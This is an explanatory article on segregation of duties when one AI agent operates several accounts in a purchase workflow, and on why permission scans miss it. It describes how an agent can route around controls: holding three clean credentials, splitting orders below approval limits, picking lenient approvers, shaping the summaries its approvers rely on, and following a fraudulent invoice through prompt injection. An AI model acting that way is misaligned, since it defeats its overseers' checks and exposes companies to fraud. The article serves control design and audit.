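# Segregation of duties when one AI agent takes part in several stages of a business process

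## What is segregation of duties, and how is it checked?

Segregation of duties (SoD), or separation of duties, means dividing a sensitive task so that no single party can complete it. A classic example is a cheque that needs two signatures. Organisations do the same with purchases, payroll, software changes and the granting of access rights, where one person acting alone could take money, do damage or make a mistake that nobody notices. In a company that runs on business software, the division mostly takes the form of permissions. For example, one account may approve a purchase and a different account may pay for it. Checking the division therefore mostly means searching for combinations of permissions that nobody should hold.

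AI agents have begun to take over steps in these processes. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through other software. It might, for example, read an invoice, fill in a form, send a message, and choose each next action based on the result of the last. People designed SoD for human staff, so it helps to be exact about what it requires and what its designers assumed.

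### The definition and the two aims

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, also writes the internal-control standards for federal agencies. Its *Federal Internal Control Standards* of May 2025, commonly known as the Green Book, directs management to divide key duties among different people "to reduce the risk of error, misuse, or fraud", so that no individual controls every key aspect of a transaction.

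The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another US federal body, addresses SoD as part of computer security. Control AC-5 in its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), requires an organisation to identify and document which duties of individuals need separating, and then to define access authorisations in its systems to support that separation. The second requirement makes SoD a question about permissions. NIST issued a minor update of the catalogue in August 2025, and AC-5 is not on the list of changes.

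GAO gives two aims for segregation of duties, preventing fraud and catching errors, and Microsoft gives the same two in the instructions for its finance software. NIST's discussion of AC-5 mentions only the first, as the risk of abused privileges and of "malevolent activity without collusion". The difference matters in practice because preventing fraud requires a second person who has no share in the gain, while catching errors requires one who looks at the matter afresh, which honesty alone does not ensure.

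Both aims assume that two people with separate judgement and separate interests are less likely to make the same mistake, or to join in the same fraud, than one person is to go wrong alone. GAO states the aims but does not measure how far this assumption holds. As an invented example, suppose a clerk enters a wrong bank account number in 2 purchases out of 100, and a colleague who checks the entries misses a wrong number 1 time in 10. Then 2 wrong payments in 1,000 go out, instead of 20. But this result holds only if the colleague misses 1 in 10 of the errors that this clerk actually makes. If both of them copy the number from the same forged invoice, the colleague will miss nearly all of those errors, and the rate will rise back towards 20 in 1,000.

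For fraud, the corresponding failure is collusion. GAO acknowledges that SoD cannot absolutely prevent managers from overriding controls, because two or more employees may act together, and NIST includes the same limit in its wording with the phrase "without collusion". SoD raises the number of dishonest people a fraud needs from one to two, so it gives no further protection once two suitably placed people have agreed to act together.

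### Four duties and one purchase

GAO's Green Book lists four responsibilities to keep separate: authorising transactions, processing and recording them, reviewing them, and handling the related assets. These are usually called authorisation, recording, checking and custody. Elsewhere the Green Book lists only three: authority, custody and accounting. Microsoft's archived glossary entry *segregation of duties* has five because it lists verification and periodic review separately. In every version, different people authorise transactions, hold the assets and keep the records.

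Business software tends to arrange work as request, approval and execution, and the four duties only roughly match those three stages. Approval is authorisation. Executing a payment is custody, because whoever can release money from the company's bank account effectively holds it. The request is a form of recording, since every later stage relies on what the requester typed in. Checking has no stage of its own. The approver does part of it by comparing the request with the budget and the need, and somebody does the rest after the payment by comparing the ledger with the bank statement. A company can therefore assign a different person to each stage and still have nobody doing the fourth duty.

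The example from here on is a simple purchase. Its workflow, the sequence a company follows to complete one type of transaction, has four steps.

| Step | What happens | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| s1, create supplier | Someone enters a new supplier's name and bank account | Recording |
| s2, raise request | Someone asks to buy something from that supplier | Recording |
| s3, approve request | Someone agrees to the purchase | Authorisation, with some checking |
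| s4, release payment | Someone sends the money | Custody |

A conflict rule forbids the same party from holding two particular permissions or performing two particular steps. The three rules here forbid the pairs (s1,s4), (s2,s3) and (s3,s4).

The pair (s1,s4) would let one person set up a sham supplier with a private bank account and later send it money, without anyone else checking the bank details against a real company. Software vendors use much the same pair as their standard example. *Building a Rule Set*, a training text from the German business-software company SAP, gives the example of a user who can maintain supplier records and start payment runs. The pair (s2,s3) would let people approve their own requests. The pair (s3,s4) would combine authorisation and custody, so the person who approves a purchase would also send the money for it.

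Four steps make six possible pairs, so the three rules leave three pairs allowed: (s1,s2), (s1,s3) and (s2,s4). A stricter company might forbid some of these too. Any three of the four steps include at least one forbidden pair, so an account that obeys the rules can hold at most two steps, and a complete purchase needs at least two accounts. If there are exactly two, one must hold s1 and s3 and the other must hold s2 and s4.

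### Permissions, roles and the accounts behind them

A permission is the right to perform one kind of action in a system, such as creating a supplier record. Administrators usually bundle permissions into roles, so a new purchasing clerk receives every permission in the "purchasing clerk" role at once. Some products add a layer between roles and permissions. According to 365 Community's *D365FO Security Myth*, roles in Microsoft's finance software contain duties, duties contain privileges, and the conflict rules apply to duties.

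A system grants permissions to identities, which are the accounts or credentials it recognises, whether a person, a program or an agent uses them. Most employees have a personal account. Programs use service accounts, such as the one that logs in to send the nightly payment file to the bank. A delegated credential lets an agent act in a person's name, with some or all of that person's rights. For example, if a purchasing manager connects an AI agent to her login to clear her queue of requests, the purchasing system applies her rights to whatever the agent does.

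An agent can reach a system through its own service account or through somebody else's rights, and nothing technical stops it from using both. The official texts address this only indirectly. NIST's discussion of AC-5 concerns dividing functions among "individuals or roles". The next control, AC-6, covers least privilege, the principle of granting only the access that a task needs, and expressly includes "processes acting on behalf of users".

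### The permission search, step by step

The standard check, static SoD analysis, searches assigned permissions for breaches of conflict rules but does not examine actual transactions. SAP and Microsoft both supply software for it, and their manuals use different terms for largely similar methods.

The work starts with a list of sensitive permissions, which takes people who know the business to draw up. In SAP's training example, which covers payroll, the manager who owns the process lists the steps that call for separate access (simulating the payroll run, releasing it, running it for real, preparing the bank transfers, creating the payment file) and then looks for combinations from which one user could profit. For example, an employee who can process payroll can raise their own pay if they can also change salary data, or collect money for hours that nobody worked if they can also enter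 working hours. In the purchase example, the list consists of the four permissions that allow s1, s2, s3 and s4.

The next step is to define the conflict rules. In Microsoft's software, an administrator fills in a form with a first duty, a second duty, the severity of the risk, a description of it, and measures to reduce it. SAP's version is more complex because users can often do the same thing through several screens or programs, and a rule that covered only one of them would be easy to bypass. An SAP "risk" therefore names two or more functions, each function lists all the technical actions that accomplish it, and the software generates a rule for every combination. In an example from the technical publisher SAP PRESS, the functions "Maintain Purchase Orders" and "Manage Goods Receipt" contain two transactions each, which makes four rules. In general, *m* actions in one function and *n*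 in the other make *m* × *n* rules. SAP delivers a ready-made rule set for common processes but describes it as a template for each company to adapt. Adapting it matters because the search can only find breaches of rules that somebody has entered.

The software then expands roles into permissions. If identity $i$ has the set of roles $R(i)$, and each role $r$ carries the permissions $P(r)$, then the identity can do everything in

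$$P(i)=\bigcup_{r\in R(i)}P(r),$$

which is simply all its roles' permissions pooled together.

An identity $i$ breaches the rule $(a,b)$ when $P(i)$ contains both $a$ and $b$. For example, Clerk A has the role "supplier records", which permits s1, and the role "payments", which permits s4. Neither role breaches the rule on its own, but together they permit both s1 and s4, so the account breaches the first rule of the purchase example. Clerk B also has "supplier records", along with "purchase requests", which permits s2. No rule forbids (s1,s2), so Clerk B's account passes.

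Clerk A shows why the software has to check both roles and users. Microsoft's *Identify and resolve conflicts in segregation of duties* describes a process in which the administrator first validates each role against the rules, then verifies which roles are assigned to each user. After that, the software enforces the rules automatically, and an administrator who tries to give a user a conflicting role gets an error message. Microsoft warns that creating a rule does not trigger a check, so existing conflicts go undetected until someone runs the validation. The software also does not verify users who get their roles through groups in Active Directory, Microsoft's central directory of accounts. An organisation that assigns roles this way could receive a report that shows no conflicts but leaves those users out.

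A forbidden pair can also span two systems, for example when supplier records are kept in the accounting software and payments are made through a separate treasury program. For this reason, NIST tells organisations to consider their systems as a whole, and SAP classifies risks as single-system or cross-system according to where the functions run.

People then have to decide what to do with each conflict on the list. Some will be false alarms, and SAP's *Analyzing Access Risks* suggests that auditors and regulators can help to tell these from true conflicts. The first choice for a true conflict is to remove it. SAP's *Remediating Access Risks* recommends cleaning up roles before users. One role with three conflicts, assigned to 3,000 users, produces 9,000 violations, and correcting that role clears them all. Administrators can simulate a change before making it, to see whether removing one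 conflict creates another. Clerk A's conflict can be fixed at the user level, by taking away one of the clerk's two roles.

Sometimes a conflict cannot be removed, as in a small office where one person may have to do two jobs that a larger firm would split. The organisation can then accept the conflict and add a compensating control, which is a check that reduces the resulting risk. Microsoft's suggestions include more detailed reviews of the process and a monthly review by a manager. Its software also requires administrators to enter a reason when they override a conflict. SAP's *Mitigating Risks* treats accepting a conflict this way as a last resort, and asks for periodic review of whether the control works and whether the user still needs the access. GAO likewise says that management designs alternative controls where segregation is impractical, for example because of limited personnel.

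### What the search does well

The search can block a bad combination of roles when an administrator tries to assign it, before any money moves. GAO tells managers to consider such preventive controls first because they generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources. The search also checks every account in its scope against every rule, whereas an auditor who samples transactions sees only the sample. It takes little effort to repeat, and it catches combinations that a human reviewer would not easily spot, because the two halves of a forbidden pair may come from roles that different administrators assigned years apart.

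The same method works unchanged for an AI agent that has a single account of its own. Suppose the company gives a purchasing agent a service account with the role "purchase requests" so that it can reorder stationery. Some months later, a manager who is tired of approving these orders has the role "purchase approvals" added to the same account. The account now permits both s2 and s3. If the company includes service accounts in the scan, the software reports a breach of the second rule, as it would for a clerk.

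The result concerns what an account could do, and it can mislead in both directions about what happens in practice. Clerk A's account breaks a rule even if Clerk A has never released a payment. Conversely, a clean result contains no information about who did what in any particular case, a case being one run of the workflow, such as one purchase from request to payment. (Dynamic forms of separation, which take account of what each party has already done in the case, address that second point.)

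SAP defines an SoD risk as a combination of actions or permissions that creates a vulnerability when a company assigns it to "a single employee", and SAP's *Preparing the Setup of Access Analysis Service* describes one individual who can control a process from beginning to end without involving others. Both definitions are about people, but the software checks accounts, one at a time. Checking accounts is equivalent to checking people as long as each account belongs to one person and no person has more than one account.

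## How can one agent control a process without triggering a permission conflict?

An AI agent can operate several accounts, including other people's. The permission search can then find no conflict in any single account, even though one agent carries out the whole purchase.

### Three clean accounts and one agent

Suppose the company divides purchasing among three credentials. A buying service account can create suppliers (s1) and raise requests (s2). The purchasing manager can approve requests (s3) and has set up a delegated credential that carries this right. A payment service account can release payments (s4). As before, the conflict rules forbid the pairs (s1,s4), (s2,s3) and (s3,s4).

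| Who or what holds the permissions | Permitted steps | Forbidden pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Buying service account | s1, s2 | None |
| Manager's delegated credential | s3 | None |
| Payment service account | s4 | None |
| One agent that operates all three | s1, s2, s3, s4 | (s1,s4), (s2,s3), (s3,s4) |

The search covers only the three credentials. The buying account is the only one with two permissions, and no rule forbids the pair (s1,s2), so all three pass. The company used three accounts, although its rules required only two.

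Suppose that in March the IT department connects a purchasing agent to the buying account so it can reorder stationery. In May the manager connects the same agent to her login and lets it approve routine requests. In July the finance department lets it use the payment account to pay approved invoices on their due dates. None of these decisions changes any account's permissions, so the software has no role assignment to block, and a scan in August gives the same result as a scan in February. But the agent can now create a supplier, order from it, approve the order and send the money.

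The party that matters is the controller, meaning the person or agent that decides what an identity does. If controller $c$ operates the set of identities $K(c)$, it can do everything in

$$Q(c)=\bigcup_{i\in K(c)}P(i),$$

which pools the permissions of all those identities. The search tests each $P(i)$ separately, whereas the separation depends on $Q(c)$. Here $Q(c)$ contains all four steps, so the agent breaks all three rules.

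This result depends on who really decides. If the manager considers each request herself and the agent merely passes on her decision, she is still the controller of s3. The agent then controls s1, s2 and s4, and breaks only the rule against (s1,s4). (How good her review has to be before it counts is a separate matter.)

### Several identities with one controller

The search misses the agent because it groups permissions by account, and nothing in its data links the three accounts. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) described this weakness in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, which sets out the theory behind systems that grant permissions through roles. They warned that separation of duties breaks down if one individual has two or more user identifiers. Their model requires exactly one identifier for each human being, and they left it to the organisation to ensure this because the software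 cannot.

Later work rests on the same assumption. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) proposes a rule that takes a set of roles and a number *n*, and forbids any user to hold *n* or more roles from the set. Microsoft's *Configure separation of duties checks for an access package in entitlement management* describes a check in a current product that also covers one user at a time, comparing a requested bundle of access rights with those the same user already has.

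A company can usually ensure that each employee has only one account by creating accounts from its staff records, but an agent has no staff record. Its access depends on the keys and tokens (digital passes that a program presents with each call) that its builders attached to it, as the software vendor CloudEagle notes in *Why Segregation of Duties Breaks When One AI Agent Can Approve*. Delegated credentials make an agent's actions even harder to trace to it. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents often impersonate users in ways that outside services cannot detect, for example by operating a web browser as the user would. If an agent impersonates a manager this way, the purchasing system records only the manager's name. It would be better to use a token that names both the manager and the agent.

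Cloud providers are also starting to give agents their own identities. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) previewed per-agent identities in December 2026. If the purchasing agent had to do everything under one such identity, that identity would hold all four permissions and the ordinary search would report three conflicts. This works only if the agent cannot also use the manager's login. *Governing AI Access in SAP Landscapes*, from another vendor, SafePaaS, recommends giving each agent a dedicated account with narrow rights and running the SoD check before the agent goes live. This is sensible, but each of the three accounts in the example would pass that check.

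CloudEagle claims that a breach by an agent is hard to notice because the log shows one identity at every step. This is true of an agent with a single account, but a permission search can already handle that case. The agent with three credentials leaves a less suspicious record because the log shows the buying account, the manager and the payment account, just as it would for a properly separated purchase.

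### One agent for both requester and approver

Two employees can create the same problem without any service accounts. Suppose a clerk and the purchasing manager each connect their own login to the same assistant. The clerk asks it to order five laptops, and it writes the request under the clerk's name. The manager has told it to approve routine requests, so it approves this one under the manager's name. Each person has exactly one account, as Sandhu and colleagues required, but one agent has performed both s2 and s3.

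This arrangement is easy to set up with assistants that act with the permissions of whoever is using them. SafePaaS reports that Joule, SAP's assistant, inherits the full authorisations of the user who calls it. It would therefore have the clerk's rights in one conversation and the manager's in another. If it carries a goal or notes from the clerk's conversation to the manager's, it is a single controller acting on both sides of the approval. If the conversations share only the underlying model, the situation is more like having two reviewers with the same blind spots.

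Software development has a rule for part of this problem. Programmers propose a change through a pull request, which colleagues review before anyone merges it into the main code. Copilot, an AI assistant from the code-hosting company GitHub, can write such a change when a programmer asks for it. If the project requires approvals, GitHub in effect treats that programmer and Copilot as one party and does not count the programmer's approval, so someone else has to approve the change.

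Copilot can also review code. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's full code review to pull requests that Copilot's own agent had opened. A few days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option, off by default, that lets Copilot approve changes. A company that turns this on must decide whether Copilot's approval may count for code that Copilot wrote, because discounting the human requester's approval does not cover that case.

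### Accounts outside the scan

A search for conflicts can miss a forbidden pair of permissions even when one account holds both, because nobody included that account in the search. SAP's *User Types* lists "dialog" users for individual, interactive access, "system" users for background processing and "communication" users for calls from other programs. An agent that logs in as a program would normally have one of the latter two types. But according to *User Reports*, the manual for SailPoint's SAP access tool, the tool's conflict report by default covers dialog users and users locked out after too many wrong passwords. An administrator has to select the other types.

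Companies can also deliberately exclude particular users or user groups from the regular batch analysis, for example because the business has accepted the risk (SAP, 2022). This setting affects offline reports and dashboards, but not an analysis that someone runs on the spot. An excluded account can therefore be missing from the monthly dashboard but still show a conflict when an auditor analyzes it directly.

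It is hard to say how often companies leave agents out. SafePaaS, which sells a remedy, claims that agents running on shared technical accounts rarely appear as separate identities in SAP's access tools. *Control 2.26*, part of a personal project on controls for financial firms, says that access reviews have historically not covered non-human identities. Neither source supports its claim with figures.

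An administrator can close this gap by selecting every account type and removing the exclusions. The scan would still miss the original agent with three credentials, because none of its accounts has conflicting permissions on its own.

### Steps in systems that are scanned separately

A company that scans each system separately will miss forbidden pairs that span systems. Suppose an agent has an account with the same name in the accounting software (s1 and s2), a workflow tool (s3) and the treasury program (s4), and each scan finds no conflict. The company can find the conflicts by joining the three permission lists by account name and applying its rules to the result. If the names differed, it would need a table showing which accounts belong together.

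Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, describe how such a gap could cost money. Both work at the consultancy PwC, which advises companies on controls of this kind. In their scenario, from July 2026, a global technology company runs agents on four business platforms:

- In Salesforce, an agent assesses possible customers and writes quotes.
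- In Oracle, an agent records the revenue when a deal closes.
- In SAP, an agent buys outside services needed to fulfil the contract.
- In Workday, an agent updates commission plans and recommends changes in pay.

Each agent works within its own platform, none has conflicting access, and every access review passes. After nine months, an internal audit finds that closed deals had been triggering revenue entries, purchases and higher commissions without anyone reviewing the economics of the whole transaction. The Oracle agent had recorded revenue before the outside costs were fully visible, and the Workday agent had raised commission tiers based on the same deals. In 87 cases, the commission exceeded the margin left after outside costs. In a hypothetical example, a $100,000 deal with $85,000 in outside costs leaves $15,000, so an $18,000 commission turns it into a loss.

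Acciarri and Sullivan name no company and give no data for checking the 87 cases, so their scenario illustrates the problem but is not evidence of how often it happens. It also involves several agents linked by software that passes work between them, whereas the purchase example has one agent with several accounts. The loss does not depend on AI, since four ordinary programs with the same links and commission formula could have caused it. The scenario does show how a loss can occur even when all four reviews find no problem, because the reviews covered access within each platform and the loss came from the way the steps combined.

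### Permissions that last only minutes

Several designs give agents access only while they need it, because a credential that expires in minutes is less useful to a thief than one that lasts for years. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes two designs that also keep the credentials away from the agent. In MiniScope, an intermediary handles the agent's requests within a single session. In SUDP, a user approves a standard description of one operation, and a custodian then checks the approval and carries out that operation. Even without such designs, an agent's calls to other software may begin and end faster than a conventional login session, according to *AI Identity* (2026).

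A quarterly scan can miss brief access. Suppose the company scans its accounts on 1 January and 1 April. On 12 February an agent's account receives s2 at 10:00, s3 at 10:10 and s4 at 10:20, each for five minutes. By 10:25 the agent has raised, approved and paid for a purchase, and its account no longer holds any permissions, so the April scan finds no conflict.

Scanning every minute would find nothing either, because the account never holds two permissions at once. If $P(i,t)$ is the set of permissions that identity $i$ holds at time $t$, each scan checks one such set, but the agent's control over the purchase comes from all the sets between 10:00 and 10:25. Sandhu and colleagues mention a rule that lets one person belong to two conflicting roles but not use both at the same time, and the agent obeys that rule too. To stop the agent, the system would have to refuse s3 at 10:10 because the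 same agent had raised this particular request ten minutes earlier.

Short-lived permissions can also help. In a design like SUDP, the company could require a different employee to approve each operation, so that several people again take part in the purchase. Each employee would have to make a real decision about that particular purchase, and the company would need to record the approvals because the permissions expire.

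### Influence without permission

An agent with permission only for s2 can still largely determine what happens at s3, the approval stage. Suppose it sends the manager a summary with each request, such as "existing supplier, price 4% below last year's, within budget." She approves the request based on the summary, without opening the invoice. Only she has permission to approve, but the agent chose the facts she based her decision on.

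The agent may also choose who approves its requests. If the workflow lets the requester pick any of six managers, an agent trying to get orders through quickly could pick whichever manager has approved fastest in the past. Or it may avoid approval altogether by splitting an order. If purchases below £5,000 need no approval, it could divide an £18,000 order into four of £4,500. CloudEagle describes similar splitting in workflows where an agent checks requests against a spending limit, and argues that a human reviewer would notice the pattern.

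A search of permissions cannot find this kind of control, because the agent has no permission it should not have. The agent may not have an account in the system where the decision takes effect. SafePaaS gives the example of agents that work on data copied out of SAP and influence prices, forecasts or approvals, which SAP's own workflows then carry out. For this reason, some researchers look at results instead of permissions. *AuthorityLens* (2026), for instance, measures which outcomes each group of participants can bring about.

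Assistants have long drafted recommendations for their managers, and auditors do not treat every draft as a breach of SoD. It would make little sense to treat every summary by an agent as one. The value of an approval depends on whether the approver has another source of information and uses it. A manager who compares the price with two other quotes, or asks a colleague whether the laptops are needed, has her own grounds for disagreeing with the agent. If everything she knows about the purchase comes from the agent, her approval adds little independent review.

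### How one document can affect every stage

An agent that takes part in every stage also gives an outsider a way to influence every stage. A language model receives its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the documents it reads as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes a proposal that starts from the problem that models treat tool definitions and user instructions as indistinguishable tokens, although the two have different implications for security. The text of an invoice enters the same sequence, so the model can follow a sentence written by a supplier as an instruction when it should treat it only as information. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection.

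Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice in the name of a real company. It includes a note that the company has changed banks and that the finance director has already approved the payment. If the agent accepts the note, the purchase could go as follows:

1. At s1, the agent creates a supplier record with the fraudster's bank account.
2. At s2, it raises a request that refers to this record.
3. At s3, it compares the request with the record, finds that they match, and treats the note as evidence of approval.
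4. At s4, it compares the payment with the approved request, finds that they match too, and sends the money.

The agent has made two comparisons, but everything it compared came from the same invoice. It does not need to reread the invoice, because its notes carry the false information forward. Each account has stayed within its permissions.

If separate staff handled these steps, the fraudster would have to deceive several people. The manager might know that nobody ordered anything, and the payment clerk might ring the company on its old number. One deception is enough to fool an agent that never questions what it has already accepted, just as one forged invoice can mislead two employees who both copy a number from it. An honest mistake can spread in the same way. If the agent misreads a digit in a bank account number at s1, it will compare the wrong number with itself at every later step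 and find a match.

### The AWS disruption of December 2025

An outage at AWS may be a case of an agent acting without a required second person. According to a summary of a *Financial Times* report by the news site The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes in mid-December. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. The sources also claimed that Kiro had the same permissions as its operator and that the change had not needed a second person's approval.

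Amazon confirmed only part of this, acknowledging a disruption to Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and denied that AI was the cause, saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It then added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers depend on. Amazon called the report of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement of 20 February 2026 neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

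The confirmed facts are therefore a misconfigured role, a disruption and a new requirement for peer review. They do not establish that an agent's inherited rights bypassed a second person whom the rules required. If Amazon made peer review mandatory only afterwards, the rules may not have required it for this kind of access in December. In that case, the engineer operating the agent could have made the same change alone. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer whom TechTarget interviewed, similarly said that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, and that nobody should have that much access without peer review, whether or not AI is involved.

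Amazon's account also differs from the purchase example because it involves a role that gives one person too much access. A permission search can find such a role if somebody has written a rule for it, but the three-credential agent has no such role to find.

### The objection from conventional automation

Companies have let software perform several steps of a process for decades. A payroll program may calculate salaries, prepare the bank transfers and post the entries in the ledger, all under one account. Few people would call that a breach of segregation of duties. The program has no motive to steal and does what its code specifies, so the people who could abuse it are the programmers. Companies therefore test the program before they use it, and prevent programmers from changing the live version without someone else's approval. Two people still have to agree on the program, though not on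 each payment. On this view, the same controls are enough for an AI agent because it is also a program.

The history is a little less reassuring than the objection suggests. Mastering SAP, a publication for SAP specialists, describes background accounts that span several servers and modules. It also describes a workflow account that received SAP_ALL, a profile with practically unlimited rights, when the system was first set up. The usual excuse was that nobody could log on with such an account. Auditors have become reluctant to accept that excuse, even for ordinary programs.

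CloudEagle answers the objection by arguing that SoD requires a human to authorise the transaction, and that writing a rule in advance doesn't count as authorising it. This goes too far, because it would also rule out the payroll program. CloudEagle's better argument is that someone writing a rule months ahead cannot foresee every situation. In its example, an employee who has just changed departments asks for the old department's data, and the request may satisfy the policy but still be wrong. But this also applies to any automatic rule, and companies accept some such errors in exchange for speed.

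The conventional controls work only if the tests are a good guide to how the program will behave later and nobody can change its behaviour without going through the controlled procedure.

The first condition holds less reliably for an agent. Acciarri and Sullivan note that companies can test traditional controls periodically because their behaviour is stable and follows rules, whereas agents can behave differently when their inputs or context change. An agent's answers may also vary when the input stays the same. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) asked three language models to judge computer operations, many of them dangerous, and found that repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even at the setting meant to make answers most repeatable. The study is a single preprint about computer commands, so its figures do not carry over to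 purchasing. Even perfect repeatability would not solve the problem, because an agent accepts free text, whereas a conventional payment program accepts an amount, a date and an account number and rejects most things that do not fit those fields. Testing an agent on 500 invoices therefore gives only limited assurance about the next one, which may contain a sentence that no tester thought of.

The second condition fails more clearly. A company can control changes to the agent's code, instructions and model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the related recommendation that organisations re-attest an agent's credentials when the agent or its underlying model changes. But the agent's behaviour also depends on the documents it reads, and outsiders write many of those. The fraudster in the invoice example changes what the agent does without changing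 anything under the company's change control. Conventional programs have had comparable flaws, in which an attacker disguises a command as data, but programmers can usually fix them by keeping commands and data apart. A language model has no equally firm boundary between the two.

The objection is still right about many systems that companies call agents. Suppose the model only reads the supplier's name, the amount and the invoice number. Ordinary code then matches these against an order and a delivery note, and pays only into a bank account that an employee has verified by telephone. The matching will catch most of the amounts that the model misreads. The model cannot create a supplier, approve a request or redirect a payment, whatever the invoice contains. A company can control this system much as it controls payroll, by testing the code and restricting changes to it. These controls cover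 much less of what the three-credential agent does, because the agent itself chooses the supplier, judges the request and triggers the payment, and a stranger's invoice can influence all three decisions.

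## How can a separation rule apply to a whole workflow?

A permission search examines one account at a time, so the agent with three credentials passes it. A rule for the whole workflow would have to follow a purchase from the supplier record to the payment and compare who performed each step. Computer scientists began writing such rules in the 1980s. These rules catch several things that a permission search misses, but they assume the system can identify who controls each account.

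### From paper vouchers to transaction histories

Clark and Wilson (1987) set out a security policy for businesses in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. According to Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, the policy divides a process into steps and has a different person perform each one. Clark and Wilson also suggested picking the people for a step at random, so that two dishonest employees could not count on working together. The computer did little to enforce the policy. A security administrator had to work out by hand which users could run which programs and record this in a fixed list, much like the permission lists that companies search today.

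A year later Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, attached the rule to the individual record instead. (He is the same Sandhu who later warned about people with two user identifiers.) A transaction control expression lists the steps for a record and who may perform each. As people perform the steps, the expression gradually turns into a history. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, gives the example of a cheque:

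| At the start | After two steps | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare: any clerk | Prepare: Tom | Prepare: Tom |
| Approve: any supervisor | Approve: Dick | Approve: Dick |
| Issue: any clerk | Issue: any clerk | Issue: Harry |

All three people must be different. If Tom prepared a cheque and tries to issue it after Dick has approved it, the system blocks him because his name is already on it. He can still issue cheques that other clerks prepared. Sandhu took the idea from paper forms, which have the signatures on them, whereas a database typically keeps that history in an audit trail, separate from the record.

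Such a rule would stop the agent whose single account received s2, s3 and s4 for five minutes each, because the account's name would already be on the request when the agent tried to approve it. The agent with three credentials could still complete all three steps, because each would be recorded under a different name.

The history of a single purchase is not enough to enforce the rule against (s1,s4), because a supplier record outlasts any one purchase. Suppose a clerk creates a supplier in January and in June releases a payment to it, for a request that two colleagues raised and approved. The clerk's name appears only once on the June request. Sandhu separates short-lived records, such as vouchers, from long-lived ones, such as accounts. The system keeps the full history of a voucher, but for an account it keeps only the steps that happen once, such as its creation. That is enough to stop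 someone from approving cheques on an account that they created. In the purchase example, the company would store the creator's name in the supplier record and check it at s4.

Sandhu also considered programs that make the decisions themselves, and wanted three separate programs to prepare, approve and issue the cheque, with no programmer able to modify all three. Sandhu rejected others' argument that one program could do all three steps, provided its programmer did not use it in production. Sandhu's rule is stricter than the usual treatment of payroll software. The purchasing agent would break it if one person could change the agent's instructions for every step.

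### Five kinds of separation and one agent

By 1997 the term had so many meanings that Simon and Zurko sorted them into types. The table below applies each type to the agent that uses all three credentials, first counting every account as a separate user and then counting the agent as one user.

| Type | What one user may not do | Three accounts, three users | Three accounts, one user |
|---|---|---|---|
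| Static | Belong to two conflicting roles | Misses the agent | Detects it |
| Simple dynamic | Have two conflicting roles active at once | Misses it | Misses it if it uses one account at a time |
| Object-based | Act twice on the same object | Misses it, if the supplier record and the request are separate objects | Detects it |
| Operational | Hold roles that together cover every step of the task | Misses it | Detects it |
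| History-based | Perform every step of the task on the same object or set of objects | Misses it | Detects it |

Simon and Zurko considered static separation too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to work in two conflicting roles. The dynamic types relax it in different ways. Simple dynamic separation still lets someone create an order in the morning and approve it in the afternoon. Object-based separation prevents this. It comes from Nash and Poland, who in 1990 described a commercial product for protecting financial transactions.

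Object-based separation depends on what the company counts as an object. If the whole purchase is one object, the buying account acts on it twice, at s1 and s2, and the system raises an alarm. The account's repeated use triggers the alarm, so a clerk who performed both steps would set it off too, although the company's rules allow one person to do both. Giving the agent a fourth account would prevent the alarm, even though the same agent would still perform both steps.

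History-based separation is the most flexible type. Everyone in a small team can hold every role, as long as nobody carries out a whole task alone. Taken literally, however, this forbids too little. Suppose the manager makes the decision at s3 herself and the agent performs the other three steps. The agent has not completed the task alone, so it breaks neither the operational nor the history-based rule, even if the company counts the agent's accounts as one user. But the agent can create a sham supplier and pay it. Rules about particular pairs of steps avoid this problem, and Simon and Zurko show how to write one for purchase orders, where someone can approve an order only if somebody else created it.

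Simon and Zurko's paper also considers users who have several accounts. In Adage, their experimental authorisation system, an administrator can group all of one user's accounts under a single "actor" and apply the rules to the actor. Adage cannot confirm that the grouping is complete, so administrators have to check that another way. Simon and Zurko also worried about trojan horses, programs that do harm while appearing useful. If an authorising officer ran one, it could submit both authorisations that a policy required. Their remedy was to make the officer confirm each authorisation through a channel that the program could not imitate. An AI agent with a manager's delegated credential could also submit both authorisations, even if it was not malicious.

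### Describing the workflow as a plan

Later researchers described the whole workflow mathematically, which makes it possible to check a set of rules before anyone starts work. A policy has four parts:

- $S$ is the set of steps, in order. In the purchase example, $S=\{s_1,s_2,s_3,s_4\}$.
- $U$ is the set of users.
- $A$ is the authorisation relation, which contains the pair $(u,s)$ if user $u$ may perform step $s$.
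- $C$ is the set of constraints, which are rules about two or more steps.

A plan $\pi$ assigns one user to each step, so $\pi(s_3)$ is whoever approves the request. A separation rule for steps $s$ and $s'$ is then

$$\pi(s)\neq\pi(s').$$

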